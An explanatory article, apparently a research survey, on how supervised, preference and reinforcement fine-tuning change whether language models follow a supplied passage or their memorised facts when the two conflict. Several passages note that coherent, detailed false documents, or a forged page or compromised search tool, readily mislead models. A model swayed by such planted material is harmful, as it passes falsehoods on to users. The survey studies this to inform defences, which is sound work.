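# Fine-tuning language models to follow, ignore or override their context

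## What does it mean to rely on context or on memory?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During pretraining it processes a very large body of writing, and its adjustable numbers, the weights, come to encode many facts about the world. When someone asks it a question, its answer can draw on those facts or on text included in the prompt with the question, such as a retrieved web page or a contract. The two usually agree. When they disagree, the model's fine-tuning (the further training that follows pretraining) strongly influences which of them determines the answer.

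Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with this example. The sentence about London is the context. Without it, the model would answer "Paris" from its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it can answer from its weights alone. This is a knowledge conflict, because the context implies one answer and memory gives another. The context is also counterfactual, since its answer differs from the real-world fact. A model that replies "London" is wrong about France but faithful to its context, because context faithfulness means agreement with the supplied text, whether or not the text is true. Context reliance is how often a model gives the context's answer across many such conflicts.

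Memory can also be wrong. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT who produced the film *The Cardinal*, and it named Martin Ransohoff. The producer was Otto Preminger, so a passage that names Preminger conflicts with the model's memory, as the London sentence does, but here the passage is right. GPT-4, the most accurate of the study's eight models, gave wrong answers from memory to 48.7% of the questions in PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about named entities.

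Conflicts between context and memory also occur when documents have not been altered. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared models' answers from memory with the original passages in standard question-answering datasets. The answers of Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, conflicted with the passages on 54% of the questions in Natural Questions and 82% of those in NewsQA. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 39% and 78%.

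### Three goals for training

The first goal is to make a model follow relevant context. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) count a passage as relevant only if it entails an answer to the question. A passage about the Olympic Games of 1900 and 1924 "in the French capital" is on the right topic, but it is irrelevant to the question of what France's capital is because it never names the city. In one of their test items, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and the passage has The Rolling Stones in place of the true answer. The pretrained model, a version of Google's T5, answered "Pink Floyd", but Li and colleagues wanted it to follow the passage and answer "The Rolling Stones".

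A second goal is to make the model set irrelevant context aside and answer as if the passage were absent. Li and colleagues write the two requirements together. With $M$ for the pretrained model, $M'$ for the fine-tuned one, $c$ for the context, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the answer that the context entails,

$$M'(c+q) = a \ \text{ if } c \text{ is relevant}, \qquad M'(c+q) = M(q) \ \text{ if } c \text{ is irrelevant}.$$

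When the passage is irrelevant, the training target is the pretrained model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. At test time the input doesn't indicate which case applies, so the model has to infer relevance from the wording of the passage and the question.

These two rules don't protect a model against false context. The London sentence entails an answer, so it counts as relevant, and a model that follows both rules will reply "London". To resist false context, a model needs another reason to reject it, such as a strong memory of the fact or something implausible in the passage.

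The third goal is to let the user choose between context and memory. Minder and colleagues add an intent to the prompt, which is an instruction such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". The same question with the same passage has two correct answers, Paris under one instruction and London under the other. Their measure, pair accuracy, is the share of these pairs for which the model gets both answers right.

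No single default suits every use of these models. A model's memory goes out of date, and retraining a large model whenever a fact changes is too expensive. Li and colleagues argue for supplying the new fact in the prompt instead, which works only if the prompt overrides the model's memory. But a model that readily follows its prompt is also easy to mislead with a forged page or a compromised search tool, a risk that Xie and colleagues raise about their own results. If a model's training data end before an election, for example, it has little basis for distinguishing a true report of the winner from a false one, since both contradict its memory in the same way.

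How much a model should rely on its context can change even within one conversation. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a user pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, so the model should rely closely on the text. The user then asks what critics would object to, and the model should now draw on what it learned elsewhere. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that no fixed degree of reliance suits every application, because the quality of the documents varies between them.

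### Swapped answers and coherent false passages

To measure reliance, researchers need many conflicts of a known kind, and how they create those conflicts greatly affects their results.

The older method replaces the answer in a passage with a different one. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, start from a question, a passage and an answer that is a person, date, number, organisation or location. Software replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another entity, which in the main version is of the same type and from the same dataset. In one passage about the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The method is easy to apply at scale, but it leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. Human graders judged 84% of the same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original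 passages.

Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write the conflicting passages from scratch. They first asked the model under test for its answer and supporting background, which gave them a record of its memory. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage entailed its answer. Last, they showed the model under test its own background text and discarded the question if its answer changed, reasoning that a memory so easily changed was not firm. For GPT-4, 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions remained.

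The models largely kept to their memory when given a swapped passage, even though the prompt told them to answer from the evidence, but they mostly switched to the passages' answer when given coherent ones. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 kept to their memory most on the swapped passages. When the only evidence was two generated passages that contradicted its memory, GPT-4 kept its own answer in 8.9% of the cases where it chose a side, ChatGPT in 3.7% and Llama2-7B in 2.6%.

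Xie and colleagues suggest that incoherence explains the gap. One of their swapped passages calls London the capital of the USA and, in the same sentence, the home of the Washington Monument, so the text around the swapped word still describes Washington. Detail seems to matter too. When ChatGPT saw one passage supporting each answer, it chose the conflicting answer 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% when the conflicting passage was cut to the bare answer. The one-line claim about London, with no supporting detail, is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a well-written document. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, describes a disagreement between studies that find too much reliance on memory and studies that find models ground their answers in the documents. The difference in materials probably explains part of this disagreement too.

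All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer models are also sensitive to plausibility. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer from memory. On most of the datasets, including the one that Xie and colleagues built, the models adopted the context's answer more than half the time. The exception was FaithEval, a benchmark of overtly false claims. In realistic writing tasks, the models flagged the least plausible documents almost every time but the most plausible ones only about a quarter of the time. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) likewise finds that instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on instructions paired with responses, often reject a swapped fact when it is stated briefly but accept the same kind of falsehood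 in a credible passage.

### Scoring reliance

Before scoring a model's answers, researchers have to check that it remembers the fact being tested, since a model that never learned the capital of France has no memory for the context to contradict. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no passage in the prompt. Longpre and colleagues required only that the model answer correctly when given the original passage, which shows that it can produce the answer but not that it can do so without the passage.

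Each reply to a counterfactual context then falls into one of three groups: the original answer, the substituted answer, or something else. Counterfactual accuracy is the share of replies that give the context's answer. Parametric accuracy is the share, on the same prompts, that give the answer from memory. The memorisation ratio of Longpre and colleagues compares the two and leaves the rest out:

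$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones. Suppose a model sees 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 30 times, the substituted answer 50 times and some other answer 20 times. Its counterfactual accuracy is 50%, its parametric accuracy is 30%, and its memorisation ratio is 30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375. A second model that gives 3 original answers, 5 substituted ones and 92 others has the same ratio, although it is close to useless. This matters in practice because Longpre and colleagues found that their altered passages often led models to give answers that matched neither source, so the ratio is best read alongside counterfactual accuracy.

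Free-form replies are also hard to score because one reply can contain both answers. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by offering three options: the memory answer, the conflicting answer and "uncertain". This makes scoring simple, but it leaves no option for what may be the most useful reply, one that points out that the document and the model's memory disagree. When Luo and colleagues also asked for a short justification, only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict. In those replies, the model was much more likely to keep its answer from memory.

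### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on prompts paired with target answers. For each pair, it adjusts the weights to raise the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the target $y$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This objective has no term for context or memory. If the prompt contains the London sentence, training favours relying on the context when the target is "London" and on memory when it is "Paris". Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mixture of instructions and responses, few of which were chosen with knowledge conflicts in mind.

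Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to carry out such training with fewer computing resources. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) keep the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learn a correction $BA$, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. $W_0$ has size $d \times k$, $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full training adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. LoRA limits only the form of the update, so researchers can combine it with any of the objectives described here.

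Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. The classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, tracks how far training has moved the log-probability of a response $y$ to the prompt $x$:

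$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It then minimises a loss that shrinks as the chosen response gains on the rejected one, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big]$$

In these formulas $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Suppose "London" is the chosen response and "Paris" the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both responses and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the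 probability of "London" and halves that of "Paris", then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update. Swapping the two labels would train the model to resist the passage.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no target answers. The model samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each update also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for a given prompt. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains an additional network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage, the amount by which training pushes it up or down, is its reward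 minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the reward is 1 for "London" and 0 for anything else, and one of four answers in a group is "London". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so that answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four answers are "Paris", every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't push the model toward either answer. GRPO can therefore strengthen a model's tendency to answer from the context only where the model already does so occasionally.

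## Why can instruction tuning make a model ignore its context?

Many instruction-tuning examples supply a text along with the request, such as a table of scores to rank or an itinerary to price, so training on them should make a model rely more on its context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Goyal, Baek and colleagues measured context reliance every 50 steps during instruction tuning. They found that it rose at first and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They named this pattern context-parametric inversion.

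### The rise and fall of context reliance

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three open models from 2023 (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), for at most two passes through the data. They plotted six of the nine possible model-dataset pairings and report the pattern in all six. Most runs used LoRA, but the pattern also appeared when they trained all of Llama2-7B's weights on TULU. They tracked ordinary progress by averaging scores on GSM8K (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (reasoning) and SQuAD (reading comprehension).

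They also wrote new conflict tests, because they saw flaws in the existing ones. Software that swaps an answer often misses some of its mentions, which leaves a passage that contradicts itself. The passages that ChatGPT wrote for Xie and colleagues mostly gave the answer near the beginning, where it is easy to find. The new tests were these:

- **Biographies.** The set covers 500 real people. All the biographies follow a similar structure, so simple code can replace names reliably. In one of them Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the *Mona Lisa*.
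- **World facts.** ChatGPT wrote passages about invented events, with the answers at varied positions, to go with 400 questions. In one passage an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat.
- **Famous quotes.** This set comes from an earlier benchmark. The model has to finish a well-known saying with a word that the prompt specifies, so that "Absence makes the heart grow" ends in "heavy" and not "fonder".

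On the world facts, Llama2-7B's context reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training on TULU and then gradually declined. On the quotes it rose from 40% to 70% before falling, and on the biographies it also rose and then fell. In the paper's opening example, it rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, so further tuning erased most of the early gain but left the model slightly above where it started.

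Goyal and colleagues saw a similar fall even when they added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt.

Neither overfitting nor forgetting fits the curves well. Overfitting usually sets in after a model has seen the same examples repeatedly, but reliance on context, as measured by the quotes test, peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Forgetting is usually a steady loss of skills that the new training data don't exercise. Here the skill first improved, and the average that includes SQuAD kept rising after reliance on context had begun to fall. SQuAD can't reveal this change because its passages agree with the facts, so a model that answers from memory still scores nearly as well.

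### Which training examples cause the fall?

Goyal and colleagues then looked for the cause by removing different parts of the training data, mostly with Llama2-7B and Alpaca. For these runs they used another test, in which a false historical passage implies, for example, that the capital of France is Lyon.

Instruction tuning can shift a model toward its memory even for facts that the tuning data never mentions, so memorising new facts that contradict the test passages does not fully explain the shift. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention a country or a capital city. Goyal and colleagues removed these examples, and the model's reliance on context in the capitals test still rose and then fell during tuning.

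The fall doesn't seem to come from a shortage of examples with context. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a separate input text, but training on those alone produced the same fall. So did training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. This is surprising, because SQuAD looks like ideal practice in using a passage.

It did matter whether the model needed the passage. In one of their examples, the prompt contains an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for. A pretrained model has already learned this, so it can produce the target without the overview. In other examples, the model needs the context only for the start of the target. Suppose the prompt names a country and asks for its five top scorers. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the earlier words of the target, so after the first name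 it can infer the country from that player and produce the remaining names from memory. If the prompt instead supplies a table of scores for an unfamiliar team, the model needs the table for every name.

Goyal and colleagues call the last kind of example context-critical, and they identify such examples by their perplexity without the context. For a question $q$ and a target of $T$ tokens, this is

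$$\text{PPL}(y \mid q) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A low perplexity means the model could predict the target without the passage. The perplexity would be 2 if the model gave every target token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gave each one a probability of 0.01.

When the model was trained again without the 25% of Alpaca's examples that had the lowest perplexity, its context reliance rose and then barely fell. The same filter eliminated the fall on SQuAD. The smaller dataset can't by itself explain the result, because reliance still fell with the context-only version of Alpaca, which was even smaller. However, the model trained on the filtered data scored lower on the standard benchmarks than one trained on all of Alpaca.

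### How attention moves to the context and back

Goyal and colleagues used a transformer with one layer and one attention head to study why examples that a model can answer from memory do no harm at first and then reverse the gain. In a transformer, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction.

The input has three tokens: a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, for example [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. The correct output during training is always the context token. The model scores every possible answer by adding up what the three tokens contribute:

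$$z = \alpha_c\, v(c) + \alpha_s\, v(s) + \alpha_r\, v(r)$$

Here $v(c)$ is the list of scores that the context token gives to the possible answers, and $v(s)$ and $v(r)$ are the lists for the subject and the relation. The attention weights $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_r$ add up to 1. The facts that the model memorized in pretraining are in $v(s)$. For example, if it learned that Bangkok is Thailand's capital, then $v(\text{Thailand})$ gives Bangkok a high score.

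In a context-critical example, $v(c)$ scores the right answer above the others, while $v(s)$ scores all answers equally. In an example that the model can also answer from memory, both score the right answer above the others, and Goyal and colleagues assume that $v(s)$ does so by a wider margin. They hold the score lists fixed and train only the attention weights, on examples of which at least half are context-critical. They prove that, for a suitable learning rate, the first training step moves attention toward the context and the second moves it back toward the subject.

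A simplified version shows where the reversal comes from. *It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the paper.* Leave out the relation token, so that the context has weight $\alpha$ and the subject has $1-\alpha$. Let the context add $m_c$ to the score of the right answer and the subject add $m_s$, with every other answer at zero, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Differentiating the training loss shows that one example pushes attention toward the context by an amount proportional to

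$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(1-p)\,(m_c - m_s).$$

Each example pushes toward the source that better predicts its answer, and the size of the push depends on $1-p$, the remaining error. Context-critical examples have $m_s = 0$ and always push toward the context. Examples whose answers are better predicted from memory always push toward the subject, but only very weakly while the model is getting them right.

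The numbers below are calculated with $m_c = 4$ for all examples, $m_s = 10$ for those that memory can answer, 100 wrong answers to choose from, and one example of each kind. They leave out the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which both pushes share.

| Attention on context | Probability of right answer, context-critical | Probability of right answer, memory can answer | Push from context-critical | Push from the other example | Net push toward context |
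|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.92 | +3.72 | −0.50 | +3.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | +3.21 | −2.13 | +1.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.42 | +2.76 | −3.45 | −0.69 |

At the start, the model does badly on the context-critical example, so that example dominates the update. As attention moves to the context, the error on that example shrinks. The error on the other example grows because less attention now goes to the better source for that example. By 0.95, the other example has the larger effect on the update, so the next step moves attention back.

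In a test where the context and memory conflict, the context adds 4 to the score of "Lyon" and memory adds 10 to the score of "Paris". Counting only those two answers, the probability of "Lyon" is 5% when attention on the context is 0.50 and 96% when it is 0.95. If the next step brings attention back to 0.80, the probability drops to 77%.

This explains the direction of the pushes better than it explains a long decline. In the illustration, the two pushes cancel at an attention of about 0.89, and a model trained in very small steps would approach that point and stay there. A reversal happens only if a step is large enough to overshoot that point. The proof by Goyal and colleagues is similarly limited, since it covers only the first two steps at a chosen learning rate. Real training also changes the score lists, so another of their results probably matters more there. They show that when the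 score lists can change, the model starts to memorise the answers to the context-critical examples. As training goes on, it becomes able to answer these examples from memory, so the pull toward the context weakens.

The one-layer model also explains why the shift extends to facts missing from the tuning data. Goyal and colleagues assume that the internal representations of all subject tokens share one component, and that those of all context tokens share another. Training that raises attention along the subject component therefore raises it for every subject, including countries absent from the tuning data. Recall questions with no context add to this effect by strengthening attention to the subject without changing how training affects the context component. However, the fall in reliance on context also occurs without these questions, in the experiment on context-only data.

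In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this. In a network with many layers, information from the context spreads to other tokens, so attention to the context itself is only a rough measure of its influence.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to filter out the examples that the model can answer without context. This lowers benchmark scores and requires data that keep the question and the passage separate, but many instruction datasets mix them in a single prompt.

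The theory suggests adding counterfactual examples instead. If the training data include [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital] with "Chiang Mai" as the target, attention to "Thailand" leads to the wrong answer, so training discourages it. Goyal and colleagues used Longpre and colleagues' method to add passages with swapped entities. In Alpaca, where they added 10% of the original data size, context reliance improved notably on the biographies, which closely resemble the added passages, but not on the famous quotes. In TULU, where they added only 1%, context reliance kept declining almost as before.

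Adding the same counterfactual examples to Alpaca lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because these examples discourage factually correct answers, which SQuAD requires. But every answer in SQuAD is also in its passage, so a model that had learned to follow passages should have kept its score. The model may have learned in part to avoid answers it had memorized, which works on altered passages but fails on ordinary ones.

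Their last remedy is to train only the query and key matrices, which set a transformer's attention weights. The value matrices stay fixed because new facts accumulate there in the one-layer model. Reliance on the context improved for the world facts but not for the biographies or the quotes, and the restriction can lower benchmark scores because the model has less freedom to learn.

In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training more heavily on context-dependent data made Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, more faithful but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

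### Chat templates and an indicator token

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, reached a similar diagnosis with a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a sentence, such as advice to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park, in a long irrelevant text and asked the model to retrieve it. This measures whether a model can find information in its context, not whether it relies on that information when it conflicts with its memory. They ran the test on eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, testing the pretrained and official instruction-tuned versions of each.

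Most of the tuned versions made more errors than the pretrained ones, but much of the difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the target's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The 7B version recalled 99.2% with the template and 99.8% without it. Tuning had therefore biased how the models responded when the markers were present, rather than destroying their ability to retrieve.

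Wang and colleagues looked for that bias in the attention weights. For each model, they chose a middle layer and the attention head in it that attended most to the user's text. In every model, this head attended less to the user's text and more to the beginning of the assistant's reply when the template was in place. To explain this, they propose that models learn during tuning to associate the user's turn with text that they can often do without.

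To test the link, Wang and colleagues scaled down attention to everything except the user's text in one head per layer. Keyword recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8% in the 13B model, closing a little under half of the gap opened by the template, and from 99.2% to 99.4% in the 7B model. These gains are small, and the researchers chose the strength of the intervention on the same test. Scores fell slightly on DROP, a benchmark of counting and arithmetic over a passage. As the researchers acknowledge, attention is at best part of the explanation.

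Their remedy keeps all the training data but labels the examples that depend on context. First they fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and use it to score each response $Y$ by how much attention it pays to the user's text $U$:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \max_{h}\ \sum_{x \in U} \text{Att}_h(y, x)$$

For each token $y$ of the response, the formula adds up the attention each head $h$ gives to the user's text and keeps the highest total. It then averages these totals over the response. A two-token response whose highest totals are 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.7. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, Wang and colleagues append a special indicator token to the user's instruction. They then fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the labelled data. Few examples in the common open datasets depended on context by this measure.

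The indicator token lets the model tell the two kinds of example apart, so it no longer has to learn one compromise between them. When the token is present at test time, the model pays more attention to the user's text. On three pretrained models and four context-dependent tasks, this training beat ordinary fine-tuning and left general performance about the same. The paper was published at NeurIPS in 2025.

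Unlike the filter of Goyal and colleagues, labelling discards no data, but someone has to decide which prompts should carry the indicator token when the model is used. Wang and colleagues also measured success on tasks where the context supplies information without competing with the model's memory, so their results don't establish that the token would make a model accept a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

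### Do newer instruction-tuned models behave this way?

*Rewired or Gated?*, from September 2026, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models newer than those Goyal and colleagues studied: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each prompt stated a false fact, either in one short sentence or in a passage that elaborated on it, and then asked about it. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the false context.

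| Model family | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Context-following fell by 41 to 50 percentage points when the context was a single sentence. When the context was a coherent passage, context-following hardly changed in Llama and Gemma and fell by 12 points in Qwen.

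The format may explain part of the first difference. A typical short prompt gives the sentence "The name of the capital city of Russia is Tokyo" and then repeats it without the last word, which the model has to supply. A base model can produce "Tokyo" by continuing the repetition, without accepting the claim. The instruct models also received these prompts as plain text, with no chat template, which is not how people normally use them. This helps to distinguish the findings, because Wang and colleagues saw retrieval recover when they removed the template, whereas the reluctance to repeat a short false claim appears even without one.

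The comparison also can't isolate instruction tuning. Companies usually apply preference training or reinforcement learning to their released instruct models too, and either could have caused some of the change. The same applies to the official models that Wang and colleagues tested for retrieval. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem because they ran the fine-tuning themselves, with no other training between measurements. In their opening example, though, Llama2-7B relied on its context slightly more after tuning than before. The large net fall in the newer models could therefore come from later training, more instruction data or the brevity of the false claims, and the available results don't separate these causes.

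### What changes inside the model

Earlier research found that when a transformer's context and memory conflict, a small number of attention heads in the later layers largely determine which one the answer comes from. Context heads raise the score of the answer in the prompt, memory heads raise the score of the remembered answer, and some heads do both. *Rewired or Gated?* examined whether tuning makes a new set of heads important (rewiring) or changes the strength of the existing ones (gating).

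To rank the heads, the researchers computed how much a small change in each head's output would shift the gap between the scores of the two answers. They then compared the ten most important heads in the base model, $A$, with the ten in its instruct version, $B$, using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the two lists share eight heads, they contain twelve different heads in total, so $J = 8/12 = 0.67$. If they share nine, $J = 0.82$. Before looking at the results, the researchers had decided to count anything above 0.6 as high and anything below 0.3 as a sign of rewiring. On the short false claims, the overlap was 0.67 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen and Gemma, far above what two random lists would give. On the coherent passages, it was 0.67 for Llama and Gemma, and Qwen's lists were identical. Only two or three heads per family switched between favouring context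 and favouring memory.

The connections between heads changed more. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. The overlap also depends on how many connections are counted. It is 0.67 for all three families with the top ten, and at most 0.47 with the top thousand. There is therefore stronger evidence that the heads stayed the same than that their connections did.

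An importance ranking shows only which heads are associated with the outcome, so the researchers also replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average value. This removes whatever information those heads carry about the particular prompt. In the base models, context-following fell by 0.83 in Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama. Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers of these models changed it by 0.03 or less on average. Suppressing the models' memory heads raised it by 0.08 to 0.20, but the increase in Llama was no larger than the change in the most extreme random trial.

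The falls were smaller in the instruct models, at 0.34, 0.12 and 0.10, but these models already followed the short claims less often. Relative to its starting rate, Gemma lost 95% of its context-following in the base version and 92% in the instruct version. Qwen lost 64% and 55%, and Llama lost 46% and 38%. The context heads thus account for a similar share of the behaviour before and after tuning, as one would expect if tuning mostly reduced their influence.

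This fits the one-layer analysis, in which training shifts the balance between two sources without removing either. It doesn't confirm that analysis, because comparing the first and last versions of a model can't show whether reliance rose in between. The researchers studied models of only 3 to 4 billion parameters and single-token answers. Between 61% and 70% of the prompts asked which sport an athlete plays. If the result holds for larger models, methods developed on a base model to adjust reliance through particular heads should also work on its instruct version.

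### Is it a fault to reject a false claim?

Goyal and colleagues treat the fall in context reliance as a failure of instruction tuning. *Rewired or Gated?* calls much the same behaviour calibrated, because the claims the instruct models reject are short, unsupported and false.

The famous quotes are hard to reconcile with that defence. A request for a saying that ends in "heavy" contains no claim about the world, so a model that writes "fonder" fails to do what the user asked without protecting anyone from misinformation. The same is true when a model is told to answer only from the passage and answers from memory. Reliance on the context fell in both cases, so at least part of the shift is a fault, even if models are right to ignore false documents.

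For ordinary questions with no such instruction, the case for resistance depends on whether the model rejects claims because they are false. The results with coherent passages suggest that it doesn't. Instruct models that mostly rejected a one-sentence falsehood followed the same falsehood 88% to 99% of the time when a few invented details came with it, so they were responding to how the claim was presented. A forger can easily add such details, and a true correction in a database or a user's message may well be one short sentence. A model with this habit is likely to reject "The company's headquarters are now in Burlington" even when it is true and recent.

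None of these experiments measured that drawback directly, because their factual tests used only contexts that contradict the truth. On such tests, a model that rejects every short contradiction gets the same score as one that distinguishes true updates from false ones. Separating the two would require a test that mixes short claims that correct a mistaken or outdated memory with short claims that are false.

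## What do preference training and reinforcement learning do to context reliance?

The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of training for two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, so researchers can separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of later training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

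### What pretraining leaves behind

Pretrained models tend to keep answers they are confident of and take less familiar facts from the context. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of the training text produce this pattern. The researchers trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented biographies, which gave each person a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. They trained on 50,000 people and held back another 50,000. They then tested whether a model could recall facts about people from training and read facts about new people from a passage, and which answer it gave when a passage contradicted a fact it had learned.

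When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to read them from a passage. Models trained on documents with two paraphrased paragraphs about each of three people learned both skills, since a model can predict the second mention from the first. But these models consistently followed the passage when it contradicted what they had memorized, even for facts they recalled with high confidence.

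Errors in 1% of the facts in the first paragraphs were enough to change this. Copying from the first paragraph now gave the right prediction at most 99% of the time, so a model did better to rely on memory once its recall was more accurate than that. In the one-layer model of Goyal and colleagues, training also favours whichever source better predicts the answer. The shift towards memory left the models able to answer only 31.5% of questions about new people from a passage by the end of training. Making a few people very common in the corpus and most people rare raised this to 84.0%, because using the context still helped the models predict facts about the rare people.

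When the training text combined repetition, a few errors and uneven frequencies, the models favoured memory for the most common 5% of people and the passage for the rarest 5%. When frequencies were uneven but there were no errors, the models followed the passage at every level of confidence. Kim and colleagues saw a similar sequence in the checkpoints of the Pythia models. Early in pretraining, these models favoured the context when it conflicted with memory. Later they favoured memory, and the largest models did so most strongly. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody varied Pythia's training text.

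Instruction tuning then reversed the preference. Pythia-6.9B gave the context's answer in 5% of conflicts before tuning on the Tulu instruction data and in 78% afterwards. The original OLMo-7B, from 2024, went from 39% to 72%. This is compatible with context-parametric inversion, because reliance on context can rise, then partly fall, and still end above where it started.

Kim and colleagues also varied the post-training data for the synthetic models. A model pretrained with errors followed passages more after brief training on clean documents. A model pretrained without errors learned to keep its confident memories after training on documents with errors, and higher error rates strengthened the effect. The researchers suggest matching the error rate to the quality of the documents a model will retrieve, though they have tested this only in toy models. All these runs used supervised training,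 so they don't show what preference training does.

### One document with two opposite claims

To measure how disagreement affects a model's reporting, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote documents in pairs. Both documents in a pair use the same template, about 264 words long, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The confirming version contains a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the opposing version says that the Sun orbits the Earth. The model has to summarise the document in one sentence. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as the document states it, and it may add a separate note that the claim is wrong. The main measure is the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries:

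$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{confirming}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing})$$

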